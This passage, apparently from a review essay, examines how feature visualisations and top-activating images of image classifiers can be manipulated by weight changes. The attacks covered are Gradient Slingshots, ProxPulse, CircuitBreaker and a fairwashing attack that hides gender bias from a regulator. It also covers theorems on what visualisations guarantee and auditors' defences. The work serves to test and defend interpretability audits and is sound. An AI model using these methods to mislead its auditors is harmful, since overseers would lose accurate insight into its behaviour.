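The synthetic visualisations hardly changed under either the push-down or the push-up attack. The most common difference in conv5 was a broad, gradual variation laid over the original pattern. After most of one channel's top photographs had become goldfish, its synthetic visualisation still suggested cats. Nanfack and colleagues think this may be because the attack mainly altered the weights of the attacked layer, which is late in the network. They do not conclude that synthetic visualisations are more robust, because they did not attack these.

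Gradient Slingshots had the opposite result. It changed the synthetic image for the wolf spider neuron, but most of the neuron's 100 top-activating photographs stayed the same. So either kind of explanation can change while the other stays largely the same.

### Hiding a gender bias

In the fairwashing attack, a regulator looks at top-activating images to see whether neurons favour one gender. Only the attacker has gender labels for the photographs. Nanfack and colleagues attacked 200 neurons in AlexNet's second-to-last layer that an automatic description tool had linked to people. They measured the balance of each neuron's top images by dividing the number showing the less frequent gender by the number showing the other. After the attack, fewer neurons had a low balance and more had a high one. In one example, the balance almost doubled.

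The classifications stayed about as biased as before the attack. The network recognised a larger share of baseball players in one gender group than in the other, and the attack reduced this gap only from 76.92 to 73.07 percentage points. One image in a group of 26 would account for that change, so the test may have involved few photographs. The gaps for bridegrooms (12.34 points) and scuba divers (5.26 points) did not change, and overall accuracy rose slightly from 56.45 to 56.56 per cent.

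A second measure is the gap between genders in how often the network predicts a class, whatever the photograph shows. For bridegrooms, this gap fell from 2.67 to 1.90 percentage points, a relative change of 29 per cent. Nanfack and colleagues describe the relative change in this measure as at most 1 per cent in every case, but that is true only of the absolute change in percentage points. Their claim that the bias survived is still broadly right, though less exact than their text suggests.

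The new top images probably describe the 200 neurons correctly. The attack brought each neuron's activations for the two groups closer together across the whole distribution, not just at the top, so the neurons did respond more evenly. But the regulator would be wrong to conclude that the network had become fairer, because the other neurons in the 4,096-neuron layer, or small differences spread over the 200, could still carry the bias to the output.

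### ProxPulse

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky designed an attack, ProxPulse, to change both a channel's top-activating images and the visualisations produced by gradient ascent. ProxPulse makes every channel of a layer respond very strongly to a few target images and to anything very close to them. Photographs that resemble the targets can then rise in the ranking, and gradient ascent tends to end up near the targets too.

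| Network and layer | CLIP-δ | Kendall's τ | Similarity of synthetic pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | 0.364 | 0.746 | 0.983 | 56.52 → 56.0 |
| AlexNet, conv4 | 0.282 | −0.276 | 0.988 | 56.52 → 55.7 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 0.126 | −0.377 | 0.975 | 80.3 → 79.62 |

The fourth column gives the CLIP similarity between the synthetic pictures of different channels after the attack. On conv5, this similarity had been 0.872 after the push-down attack and 0.911 after the push-up attack. After ProxPulse, most channels of a layer had the same top photographs and almost the same synthetic picture. Some synthetic pictures were noise, but this also happened in the original network.

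The attack had similar results on two larger networks. DenseNet-201's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 76.52 per cent, and ResNet-152's from 82.284 to 82.27 per cent. Both kinds of explanation changed in the channels shown, although the synthetic picture for one ResNet-152 channel differed from the rest. AlexNet's loss of accuracy was spread over most classes rather than concentrated in a few.

An auditor can't learn anything about a layer's channels from identical pictures, but the repetition would also look suspicious. ProxPulse, as tested, is better suited to making a layer uninterpretable than to giving one unit a believable false meaning.

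How much of the channels' old behaviour survived depended on the layer. In conv5, ProxPulse swapped the order of about 13 per cent of image pairs, compared with 23 per cent for the push-down attack, although ProxPulse changed the subjects of the top images more. It swapped 64 per cent of pairs in conv4 and 69 per cent in the ResNet-50 layer, so on average these channels now responded more strongly to the image in a pair that they used to rank lower. Since accuracy fell by less than one point, the later layers must have adapted to the new activations or worked without the old ones.

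### Visual circuits

An auditor can also examine how the earlier layers produce a unit's activation. A visual circuit is a small subnetwork that approximately reproduces the activations of one unit. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky found such circuits with a 2022 method by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, which estimates how much each small filter in the earlier layers contributes to the unit and removes those that contribute least. They then drew a diagram of the most important channels in each layer, with a synthetic visualisation of each channel.

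These circuits were fairly robust to ProxPulse. After the attack completely changed the visualisation of channel 37 in conv5, at least half of the channels drawn in each earlier layer remained, most with similar pictures, though a few had taken on the new pattern. The order of the filters by estimated contribution also stayed close to the original for ten randomly chosen channels in conv5 and ten in conv4. Pruning channel 37's circuit to about 30 per cent of its weights restored the old picture. The new picture therefore probably depends on weights that matter little for photographs.

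For conv4, though, the stability of the circuits does not show that the filters still have the same effect. The channels had partly reversed their rankings of photographs, yet the method still identified the same filters as important. It scores a filter by the absolute size of its estimated contribution, so a filter that used to raise the activation and now lowers it by as much gets the same score.

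Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, to change which filters the pruning method ranks highest while preserving the unit's visualisation and function. They attacked ten channels in each of conv3, conv4 and conv5 of AlexNet, one at a time. The new circuit diagrams shared few channels with the old ones, while the unit's visualisation usually stayed recognisable and accuracy remained close to the original 56.52 per cent. Circuits that kept more than half of the weights reproduced the original unit's activations about as well as circuits from the unaltered network did.

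One attacked channel in conv5 seems to detect round objects with a vertical axis. Its circuits before and after the attack both contain channels for circular contours, and the researchers considered both circuits plausible explanations, so plausibility did not reveal the change.

The attack has limits. In the 2026 journal version, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, the correlation between old and new contribution scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. If this is Kendall's $\tau$, as in the 2024 version, about 80 per cent of filter pairs kept their order. Attacking 30 circuits at once was less effective than attacking them separately. The combined attack lowered accuracy to 55.83 per cent, and one of the two circuits shown barely changed.

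Two later works give guarantees for circuits against changes other than weight changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of the examples used to find it, such as five. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the network's over whole ranges of small changes to the inputs. Both guarantees assume fixed weights, so a certificate for the original network would not apply after CircuitBreaker changes them.

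### Changed explanation or changed function

Bareeva and colleagues object that ProxPulse may have changed the unit itself, and this objection applies equally to the earlier attacks on top-activating images. If a channel now responds more to goldfish than to anything else, goldfish are its correct top-activating images. A list that the auditor computes will be right about which images in the dataset activate the unit most, but it may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to the rest.

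How misleading the new top images are depends on how much of the old ranking survived. The top images for channel 43 in conv5 changed from dogs, a daisy and an ear of corn to goldfish and a wig, but with a $\tau$ of 0.740 the channel still ordered 87 per cent of image pairs as before. Someone who labelled it a goldfish detector would be wrong about most of what it does, so the objection is only partly right for this channel. The objection is much stronger for the conv4 channels after ProxPulse, because their old rankings were gone and an unchanged explanation would have been misleading.

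*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* defends these experiments using an assumption called universality, that networks with the same architecture and similar performance have similar interpretations. On this view, if an explanation is completely different after a change in weights but accuracy barely changes, the explanation reflects one particular set of weights, not how networks of that kind recognise images. Stability would then be desirable even if each explanation were correct for its own network.

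I don't think we can rely that heavily on universality here, because it is a hypothesis about the networks that training normally produces, and an attacked network has deliberately been made an exception. The neuron that swaps $a$ for $10 - a$ also shows that two networks can give identical scores on every photograph and still have opposite top images for the same neuron. A method that reports those images correctly must therefore give different answers for the two networks. The attacks do show that an auditor cannot infer a unit's explanation from the network's performance, or the reverse.

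A change of function is a less convincing explanation for CircuitBreaker's results, because the attacked unit's activations still followed the original ones. But fine-tuning may have rerouted the computation, in which case the new circuit would correctly describe the new network. The pruning results give some support to this, since the new circuits could reproduce the unit's activations without the pruned filters. However, those circuits kept more than half of the weights and may still have included many of the original filters.

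## What holds for networks nobody has altered

The attacks exploit a difference between how a network responds to photographs and how it responds to synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues found the same difference in most layers of a network that nobody had altered. They also proved that even a perfect visualisation cannot guarantee correct predictions about a unit unless one already knows a great deal about the unit. Neither result shows how much a visualisation changes when the weights change by chance or through routine processing. There is little direct evidence on that question, and most of the measurements come from one study of randomly varied networks.

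### Feeding a visualisation back through the network

Most photographs of cats show fur, ears and paws, so they tend to activate some of the same units throughout a network. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those units too. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues chose ten of Inception-V1's 1,000 classes at random and generated ten visualisations of each class's output unit. They ran these pictures and ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations in every layer, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified.

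They compared activations with Spearman's rank correlation. For each of two images, one ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest, and then correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Let $r_{\text{vis}}$ be the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its own class, $r_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of one class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. The reported score is

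$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

With values of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, for example, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of the class, and a score of 0 means like a photograph of something else.

The score was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers, where a picture made for the "cat" unit had about as much in common with cat photographs as pictures of flowers or pizzas did. The score rose only in the last third, and two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but they expected agreement in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

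The curve is approximate. It comes from a sample, because comparing all classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. It is also smoothed over seven layers and leaves out layers where $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ differed by less than 0.01. Small errors still matter where the difference is just above that limit. If it is 0.02, an error of 0.005 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ shifts the score by 0.25. The test also covers only the output units of one network. Hidden units, for which nobody knows the right answer in advance, might behave differently.

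A reviewer suggested that visualisations might fail because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recomputed the two reference values on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, which they had also used to check their altered networks. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. This rules out a mild shift from the training data as the cause. However, the control compares images from the same collection, whereas the main test compares synthetic images with photographs. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have matched the main test more closely.

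### Unnatural or wrong

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. I think the check supports this conclusion as far as the path images take through the network, but it is much weaker evidence that the visualisation misrepresents what activates the unit.

Suppose a "cat" unit adds up the activations of units for fur, ears and paws. Cat photographs activate all three moderately, along with units for sofas and carpets that have no effect on the "cat" unit. A visualisation might activate the fur unit very strongly and leave the rest near zero. The rank correlation would be low, even though the picture correctly shows that fur activates the "cat" unit. In the altered networks, by contrast, the picture came from units that had no influence on the response to photographs. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases. It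 also compares every unit at every position in the image, so a visualisation that repeats a motif across the frame will differ from a photograph with one cat in the middle. Weighting each activation by its effect on the output unit would make the check more informative.

Passing the check would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Top-activating images always pass because they are photographs, but attackers have replaced those too.

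There is some evidence that visualisations of unaltered units can predict behaviour on photographs. Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise scenes and made ten variants by randomly switching off 5 per cent of the units in most layers. Four variants classified one photograph of a farm correctly, and six classified it as a barn or a vegetable garden. Most visualisations of the "farm" unit from the six failing variants contained fur or animals, which suggested that these variants failed because the photograph had no animals in it. When the researchers pasted in a tiny sheep from another photograph, all ten variants classified the image as a farm. The paper gives two similar examples. Three chosen cases don't show how often such predictions would succeed, but they would be hard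 to explain if the visualisations were unrelated to how the units behave on photographs.

### What a maximum can tell an observer

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues ask what follows from a visualisation when the search for it works perfectly. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. The observer receives the least activating image, the most activating image and both activations:

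$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}).$$

This is more than a real visualisation program provides, since gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. The observer can then use any rule $D$ to turn this information into a prediction for every other image.

One rule always works to some extent. If the observer guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, no guess can be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no rule guarantees anything better for a general neural network. For every rule $D$ and every network unit $f$, there is another network unit $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

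$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

A case with a single pixel $x$ is enough to see why. Consider

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\ 2x).$$

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so an observer can receive identical information about them. But at $x = 0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The general proof stretches the same two shapes to fit the extremes of any given unit, and a small ReLU network can compute either shape exactly.

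The function $f_1$ has many minimisers because it is zero on half the interval, but the example does not depend on this. Tilting the flat parts slightly makes each extreme unique. The values at 0.5 then become, say, 0.01 and 0.99, and the unavoidable error is still 0.49.

A second theorem covers the more modest aim of telling whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The same pair of functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, is a counterexample here too, since their values at 0.5 lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. They could also be one unit before and after a weight change, so an unchanged visualisation does not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

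Extra knowledge about the unit helps only if it is very strong:

| What the observer knows about the unit | Can the observer predict activations as accurately as desired? | Can the observer tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that fits some data distribution perfectly | No | No |
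| It is piecewise linear | No | No |
| Its activation never falls, or never rises, as pixel values increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several pixels | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one pixel | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

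For convex units, whose graphs never bend downwards, the guaranteed minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The result for linear units is surprising because a linear unit's visualisation is supposed to be the unit's own filter. The result depends on which images the search allows. For images with two pixels between 0 and 1, the units $0.99x_1 + 0.01(1 - x_2)$ and $0.01x_1 + 0.99(1 - x_2)$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ they give 0.99 and 0.01. A linear function on a square has its maximum at a corner, which shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

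If the search instead fixes the length of the input at $\rho$, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the problem disappears. For $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the extreme activations are $b \pm \rho\|w\|$, so the observer can recover both parts of the function:

$$b = \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2\rho^2}\, x_{\max}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues say that regularisation might make linear units predictable. But a unit can be fully predictable from its picture while the picture is still easy to manipulate, as the earlier one-weight example shows.

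### What the worst case leaves open

The theorems show that for any unit an observer reads correctly, there is another that would mislead them. They don't show that training produces the misleading unit often, or at all. Even the result for trained networks doesn't settle this. It counts a network as trained if it minimises the expected error on some data distribution, and the proof uses a distribution constructed to suit each function. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to find, but they leave open how likely that is.

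The theorems also concern the worst prediction error over all possible images, nearly all of which are static that no auditor cares about. If an observer knew that a unit was either $f_1$ or $f_2$, guessing $x$ for every input would give an average error of 0.25 in both cases, compared with 0.375 for always guessing the midpoint. Knowing where the maximum lies therefore reduces the average error here, even though the worst error is still 0.5.

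Tests with people suggest the same. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues, in which participants saw visualisations of a unit and chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. Participants did better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems, but the task was also easier than theirs, because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different processing paths may explain why photographs helped participants more than visualisations did. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses dataset images in an automated measure of interpretability, citing the consistently lower scores of visualisations.

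*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) examined how trained units respond away from their maximum activation. The study started from the most activating synthetic image for each of 77 output units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then searched for images that differed from it as much as possible in their pixels but still activated the unit. On average, activation fell by only 34 per cent. The new images differed mostly in brightness and contrast. When the search instead maximised the difference in the activations of a middle or late layer, texture and pose changed. A single picture therefore leaves out much of the range of images that activate a unit, though these variations are much less extreme than the worst case allows.

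### Networks with more constrained structure

Geirhos and colleagues propose two ways forward if visualisations are reliable only for simple units. Designers could build networks with simpler units, or researchers could abandon activation maximisation. To simplify units, designers could, for example, use the architecture or a penalty during training to make them more linear.

They tested whether more linear units are easier to understand, using published results on how well people interpret 84 units of Inception-V1. For each unit, they started optimisation from 20 highly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients, which would be zero for a perfectly linear unit because its gradient is the same everywhere. Units with smaller angles in the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of $-0.36$ ($p = 0.001$). But the correlation weakened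 over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02, $p = 0.86$). They call the evidence very preliminary, and the low $p$-value for the shortest paths calls for some caution because they examined many path lengths.

Limiting how steeply activations can change is another option, but the limit would have to be severe. In the one-pixel example, an activation that rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1 must be the straight line $f(x) = x$, so the observer knows the whole function. If slopes up to 2 are allowed, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both qualify and the observer knows almost nothing. If changing every pixel by up to 4/255 can take a unit from its minimum to its maximum, the unit's steepness is at least about 64 times its range, measured relative to the largest change in any pixel. The theorem already rules out a guarantee at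 twice the range when the two extreme images differ by a full pixel range. Adversarial training reduces steepness, but the attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 still succeeded.

### Random changes to the weights

Grinwald and colleagues made the most direct measurements of how visualisations vary when nobody is trying to change them. They studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. Each draw from the distribution is a slightly different network with its own visualisations. They visualised the "farm" unit in 100 networks drawn from each of several distributions.

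One distribution, KFAC, spreads the weights around their trained values, furthest in the directions estimated to matter least for the predictions. Sampling from it is therefore close to changing the weights at random while preserving the network's behaviour. The pictures from KFAC samples varied least. They fell into two groups, one with more tractors and the other with more red barns, but nearly all contained most of the same farm elements. Dropout, which switches off random units, had a much larger effect. At a rate of 5 per cent, some pictures showed mainly barns, some mainly tractors and some mainly animals, and at 25 per cent the pictures varied even more.

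To measure variation, Grinwald and colleagues trained a network to convert each picture into a list of numbers that changes little when the picture is cropped, flipped or recoloured, then computed the variance of these lists. To check how much each visualisation's random starting point mattered, they made five visualisations for each of 100 networks. Pictures from the same network were far closer together than pictures from different networks, so the weights caused most of the variation.

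However, they trained a separate measuring network for each kind of distribution, which makes the variances hard to compare exactly. They also report accuracy only for the averaged predictions of 50 networks, which can stay accurate even when the individual networks disagree, as the farm photograph showed. The averaged predictions were 54.78 per cent accurate for KFAC, 55.68 per cent for 5 per cent dropout and 51.69 per cent for 25 per cent dropout, compared with 55.57 per cent for a single trained network.

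Across 100 sets of networks, the variation in visualisations had a correlation of 0.83 with the uncertainty of the averaged predictions. Where the visualisations varied more, the networks' behaviour probably did too. Explanations should vary with behaviour in this way, whereas a manipulation attack produces the opposite pattern.

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) used random weight changes to improve visualisations. They multiplied every weight by a random number close to 1, with enough noise that the network lost about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance. They then searched for one image that maximised a unit's average activation over several noisy copies of the network. For output units of a ResNet-18, the resulting images looked more vivid and recognisable than the standard ones. This suggests that the copies had much in common, but the comparison was by eye, and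 the best image on average need not be close to the best image for any single copy.

Studies that report only accuracy provide indirect evidence about visualisations. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered individual weights in classifiers for small images. Some alterations to the largest 10 per cent of weights reduced accuracy by 45 to 80 per cent, while altering random weights reduced it by 3 to 7 per cent. About a third of the largest weights had hardly any effect. For a linear unit, the largest weights also dominate the visualisation, so the weights that matter most for accuracy may be among those that matter most for visualisations. This is a guess, because the study included no visualisations.

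### Retraining from another seed

Training the same architecture again from different random weights changes almost every weight. Comparing a hidden unit across runs makes little sense without further work, because two hidden units can swap all their incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes. Unit 12 in one run therefore has no particular connection to unit 12 in another. Output units keep their meaning across runs because the class labels fix it.

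For the "farm" unit, Grinwald and colleagues compared ten training runs and sampled several networks around each trained network. The pictures fell into about ten groups that mostly matched the runs. However, seven of the groups were similar in content, and the pictures differed less, by the variance measure, than those from networks with 5 per cent dropout.

In a second experiment, networks of different widths were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and "castle" was visualised in 1,000 networks per width, 100 from each of ten runs. As width increased, pictures from different runs became more alike, while pictures from networks sampled around the same run became more varied. In the widest networks, the runs were hard to tell apart by their pictures. The narrowest network was only 27.96 per cent accurate and produced poor pictures, but the trend continued among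 the accurate networks and appeared on two other datasets. Wider networks therefore seem to give more repeatable pictures when retrained, although they were also easier to manipulate in the experiments with Gradient Slingshots.

### Further training, pruning and quantisation

Several studies follow units through further training. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) visualises individual Inception-V1 neurons before, during and after adaptation to a new task. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) adapts the same architecture to classify paintings by style, and gauges how far a channel has drifted by the share of its 100 most activating images that are the same before and after training. In a language network, *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021) tracks each neuron's ten most activating words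 as training moves from news to social media.

These comparisons are useful for studying learning, but training on a new task is meant to change what units do, so a changed visualisation doesn't show that the method is unreliable. Further training on the original task is more relevant, and the best evidence is still Nanfack and colleagues' attack-free baseline, which barely changed AlexNet's top-activating images.

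Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) examines its effects with network dissection, which labels each unit with the visual concept that best matches its responses (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). After 89 per cent of the parameters were removed, nearly 80 per cent of the interpretable units remained so, and about 70 per cent of such units kept the same concept. This stability is notable, particularly since the procedure retrains the pruned network from close to its initial weights. But the labels come from responses to natural images, so a unit could keep its label while its synthetic visualisation changed.

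Quantisation rounds weights to a limited set of values to save memory. None of the studies above tests it, but the earlier bound for a single unit gives a rough idea of its effect on top-activating images. With 256 evenly spaced values between $-1$ and 1, rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. If the incoming activations add up to 50, the unit's activation could change by about 0.2. If the gap between the ninth and tenth images is 0.3, the top nine could then change, because the ninth image's activation could fall while the tenth's rises. In practice, rounding errors mostly cancel. If the 50 is spread evenly over 500 inputs and the errors are independent, the typical change is only about 0.005. These estimates cover one unit's own weights, not the errors that build up through earlier layers, and they don't limit how much a synthetic image with a flat peak could change.

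None of these studies combines all the measurements needed on hidden units, which would mean applying noise, pruning, quantisation and further training to a trained network at several known sizes, and recording each unit's visualisation alongside its activations on photographs. Until someone does this, a different visualisation after a routine change could mean either that the unit now does something else or that only the visualisation has changed.

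## Defences, and attacks as baselines for comparing them

An auditor who doubts a visualisation can inspect the network's architecture, compare its weights with a trusted copy, generate the picture in a different way, or look at the photographs that activate the unit most. Looking at the photographs has the best experimental support. Bareeva and colleagues tested this check in two networks, and in both the photographs still showed what the unit originally detected. But the ProxPulse attack also changes which photographs activate the unit most. Nobody seems to have compared several defences against several attacks.

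### Inspecting the architecture

The attacks by Geirhos and colleagues add units, so an auditor who knows the intended design can find them by listing the network's layers and their sizes. Some additions would be easy to spot. The attack on Inception-V1 stores a freely chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa, in a single filter of 224 by 224 pixels, while the largest filters in the normal network are 7 by 7. The auditor can then remove the suspicious units and run the photographs again. In the ResNet-50 attack, no prediction would change, because the added units are inactive on photographs, and the auditor would see no obvious reason for them to be there.

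This check is much weaker when a company has designed its own network, because there is no public design to compare it with and many legitimate networks contain branches that switch on only for certain inputs. An auditor could still look for units that never activate on any photograph, but ordinary training sometimes produces a few of these too. A test that flags only such units would also miss the attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose added units responded to a few photographs.

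Gradient Slingshots and ProxPulse leave the architecture unchanged, so inspecting it can't reveal them.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A checksum, a short code computed from a file, will almost certainly change if a single weight does. An auditor with a copy of the original network would therefore catch every attack described here by comparing checksums. For many of the experiments, anyone could download the originals, because Bareeva and colleagues took their ResNet-50 and vision transformer from a public software library and their CLIP network from OpenAI.

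However, developers often have good reasons to change public weights. In the honest version of the weapon detector, the CLIP network stays as OpenAI released it and only a small classifier on top is new. After the attack, the CLIP weights no longer match OpenAI's release. The developer would have to explain the difference, but could plausibly claim to have adapted the network to pictures of weapons. The size of the change might help to test that claim, but the attack papers do not report how large a manipulation attack's changes usually are.

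A trusted copy is more useful if the auditor also runs it on photographs. If both networks have nearly the same activations but give different visualisations of the same unit, that is the discrepancy manipulation causes. If the activations differ too, the unit's function may really have changed.

If a developer trained a network from scratch, the developer may be the only source of a copy, so one could try to verify the training itself. *OVIG* (2026) proposes doing this with gradients, and one of its experiments shows that a good test score is not enough to establish that training was honest. An attacker tampered with the training of a ResNet-152 to manipulate the results for ten chosen samples, altering 100 of the 10,000 training steps for each. All ten attempts succeeded, but accuracy barely changed. Top-1 accuracy was 93.06 per cent, compared with 93.14 per cent for an honest run, and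 top-5 accuracy was 99.79 per cent in both. In the language model Qwen3-4B, accuracy on individual tokens was 0.024 percentage points higher in the attacked run. These attacks did not target visualisations, so the experiment doesn't show whether *OVIG* would detect Gradient Slingshots.

### Changing the visualiser or its starting point

The auditor controls the visualisation program, and could keep the choice of program and settings secret until the developer has handed over the network.

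Bareeva and colleagues tested how well Gradient Slingshots carries over to another visualiser by applying MACO, a method popular for transformers, to the "broccoli" neuron they had already attacked in a vision transformer. MACO also adjusts an image's Fourier coefficients, but it restricts what the search can change. Over 100 runs, the MACO pictures matched the description of the attack's target (sea lions) more closely than the description of broccoli, so MACO did not recover the original subject. The pictures looked like tiled versions of the earlier ones because MACO's recommended settings crop the image to 20–25 per cent of its area at each step.

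The attack's transfer is unsurprising because the two methods search in similar coordinates. A visualiser that works very differently might resist the attack better. The test covers only one neuron in one network, and Bareeva and colleagues call it preliminary evidence. In that network, the attack had hidden the broccoli without closely reproducing the target image. The result therefore shows that the concealment carried over, but it doesn't show that an attacker can make MACO display any chosen picture.

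*VITAL* is a more promising candidate in principle because it aligns the synthetic picture with the distribution of real images. Gradient Slingshots reshapes activations far from photographs, so a search that stays closer to photographs might avoid the reshaped region. This is an untested guess, and an attacker who expected *VITAL* could try to reshape a different region.

The auditor could also start the search from a different point. Standard visualisation libraries start from random noise centred on zero, so the attacker can predict roughly where the search will begin. The convergence proof for Gradient Slingshots applies only to starting points in the region the attacker has prepared. But starting points well outside that region may also lead to the false peak, and the auditor doesn't know how far they extend.

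In the main experiments of Bareeva and colleagues, every search started from noise centred on zero, the starting point the attack is designed for, so the results do not show how often other starts would recover the original picture. In the one relevant result, which concerns a different attack, starting from a photograph did not help against the units added to ResNet-50.

### Checking the picture against photographs

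Bareeva and colleagues propose detecting Gradient Slingshots by comparing a unit's visualisation with the natural images that activate it most. The better the attack preserves the unit's activations on natural images, the more clearly those top-activating images should differ from the false visualisation.

They tested the idea on the wolf spider neuron, whose visualisation the attack had changed to a Dalmatian, and on the weapon detector's rifle feature, whose visualisation it had changed to a penguin. In both cases, the nine most activating test images showed largely the same subjects before and after the attack. The Jaccard overlap between the top 100 images before and after was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider neuron. The test set included 40 photographs of gentoo penguins, but none appeared in the rifle feature's top 100. The feature had become slightly more responsive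 to them (its AUROC for that class rose from 0.50 to 0.62), but not enough to bring any into the top 100.

The size of the list partly explains why the overlap is as low as 0.56. The test set contains only 50 wolf spiders, so at least half of the top 100 images must show something else. If the roughly 72 shared images included all 50 wolf spiders, then about 22 of the other 50 images also stayed, and none of the images that dropped out showed a wolf spider.

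An auditor should look at more than one of a neuron's top-ranked images. After the attack, the wolf spider neuron's top image was a Dalmatian, which would have seemed to confirm the false visualisation, but it was the only Dalmatian in the top 100. In further tests, Bareeva and colleagues found that the attack could substantially change the highest-ranked images, but that images further down the list often showed the original subject.

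Calculating the overlap requires the original network, which the auditor may not have. Without it, the auditor can still compare the altered network's visualisation with the same network's top-activating images. A visualisation of a Dalmatian would be suspicious if the top images were spiders. The comparison needs a suitable collection of photographs. If the collection contained no rifles, the rifle feature's top images might be umbrellas or drills, and the auditor could easily misinterpret the feature. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their check relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of image.

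ProxPulse exposes a more serious weakness because it moves both kinds of image towards the same targets. The images can then agree even though neither kind shows what the unit used to detect. The push-up attack would cause a mismatch, but an auditor who trusted the photographs would be wrong about which kind of image had changed.

A mismatch can also occur in a network that nobody has manipulated. For example, the GoogLeNet unit that activates on animal faces and cars might have a visualisation of a face while its top images are mostly cars. The more often this happens, the less useful the check is, and Bareeva and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

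### Comparing units and pruning the network

An auditor could detect ProxPulse without a trusted copy of the network by comparing every pair of pictures, because the attack gave most channels of a layer near-identical ones. The ResNet-50 attack by Geirhos and colleagues also produced near-identical pictures, so the comparison would detect it too. It would miss Gradient Slingshots, which targets a single unit.

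Pruning is another possible defence, since it restored an AlexNet channel's original picture after ProxPulse. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* suggests that an observer could notice the manipulation this way. An auditor might visualise each unit at several pruning levels and investigate any sudden change in what the picture shows. However, heavy pruning can also change the picture of a unit that has not been manipulated. The paper does not report how often this happens, and an attacker might learn to put the false picture in weights that pruning keeps.

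### Gradient Slingshots and ProxPulse on one neuron

A defence has not achieved much by stopping a weak attack, so judging it requires knowing how strong the attack was. The usual way to find out is to compare the attack with others, called baselines, under the same conditions. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* used the push-up and push-down attacks as baselines for ProxPulse, and Bareeva and colleagues used ProxPulse as a baseline for Gradient Slingshots.

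Bareeva and colleagues ran both attacks on the wolf spider neuron of the same ResNet-50, with the Dalmatian as the target. They tried two settings of ProxPulse and made 100 visualisations of each resulting network.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | CLIP similarity to Dalmatian | LPIPS distance to Dalmatian | CLIP similarity to the label "wolf spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
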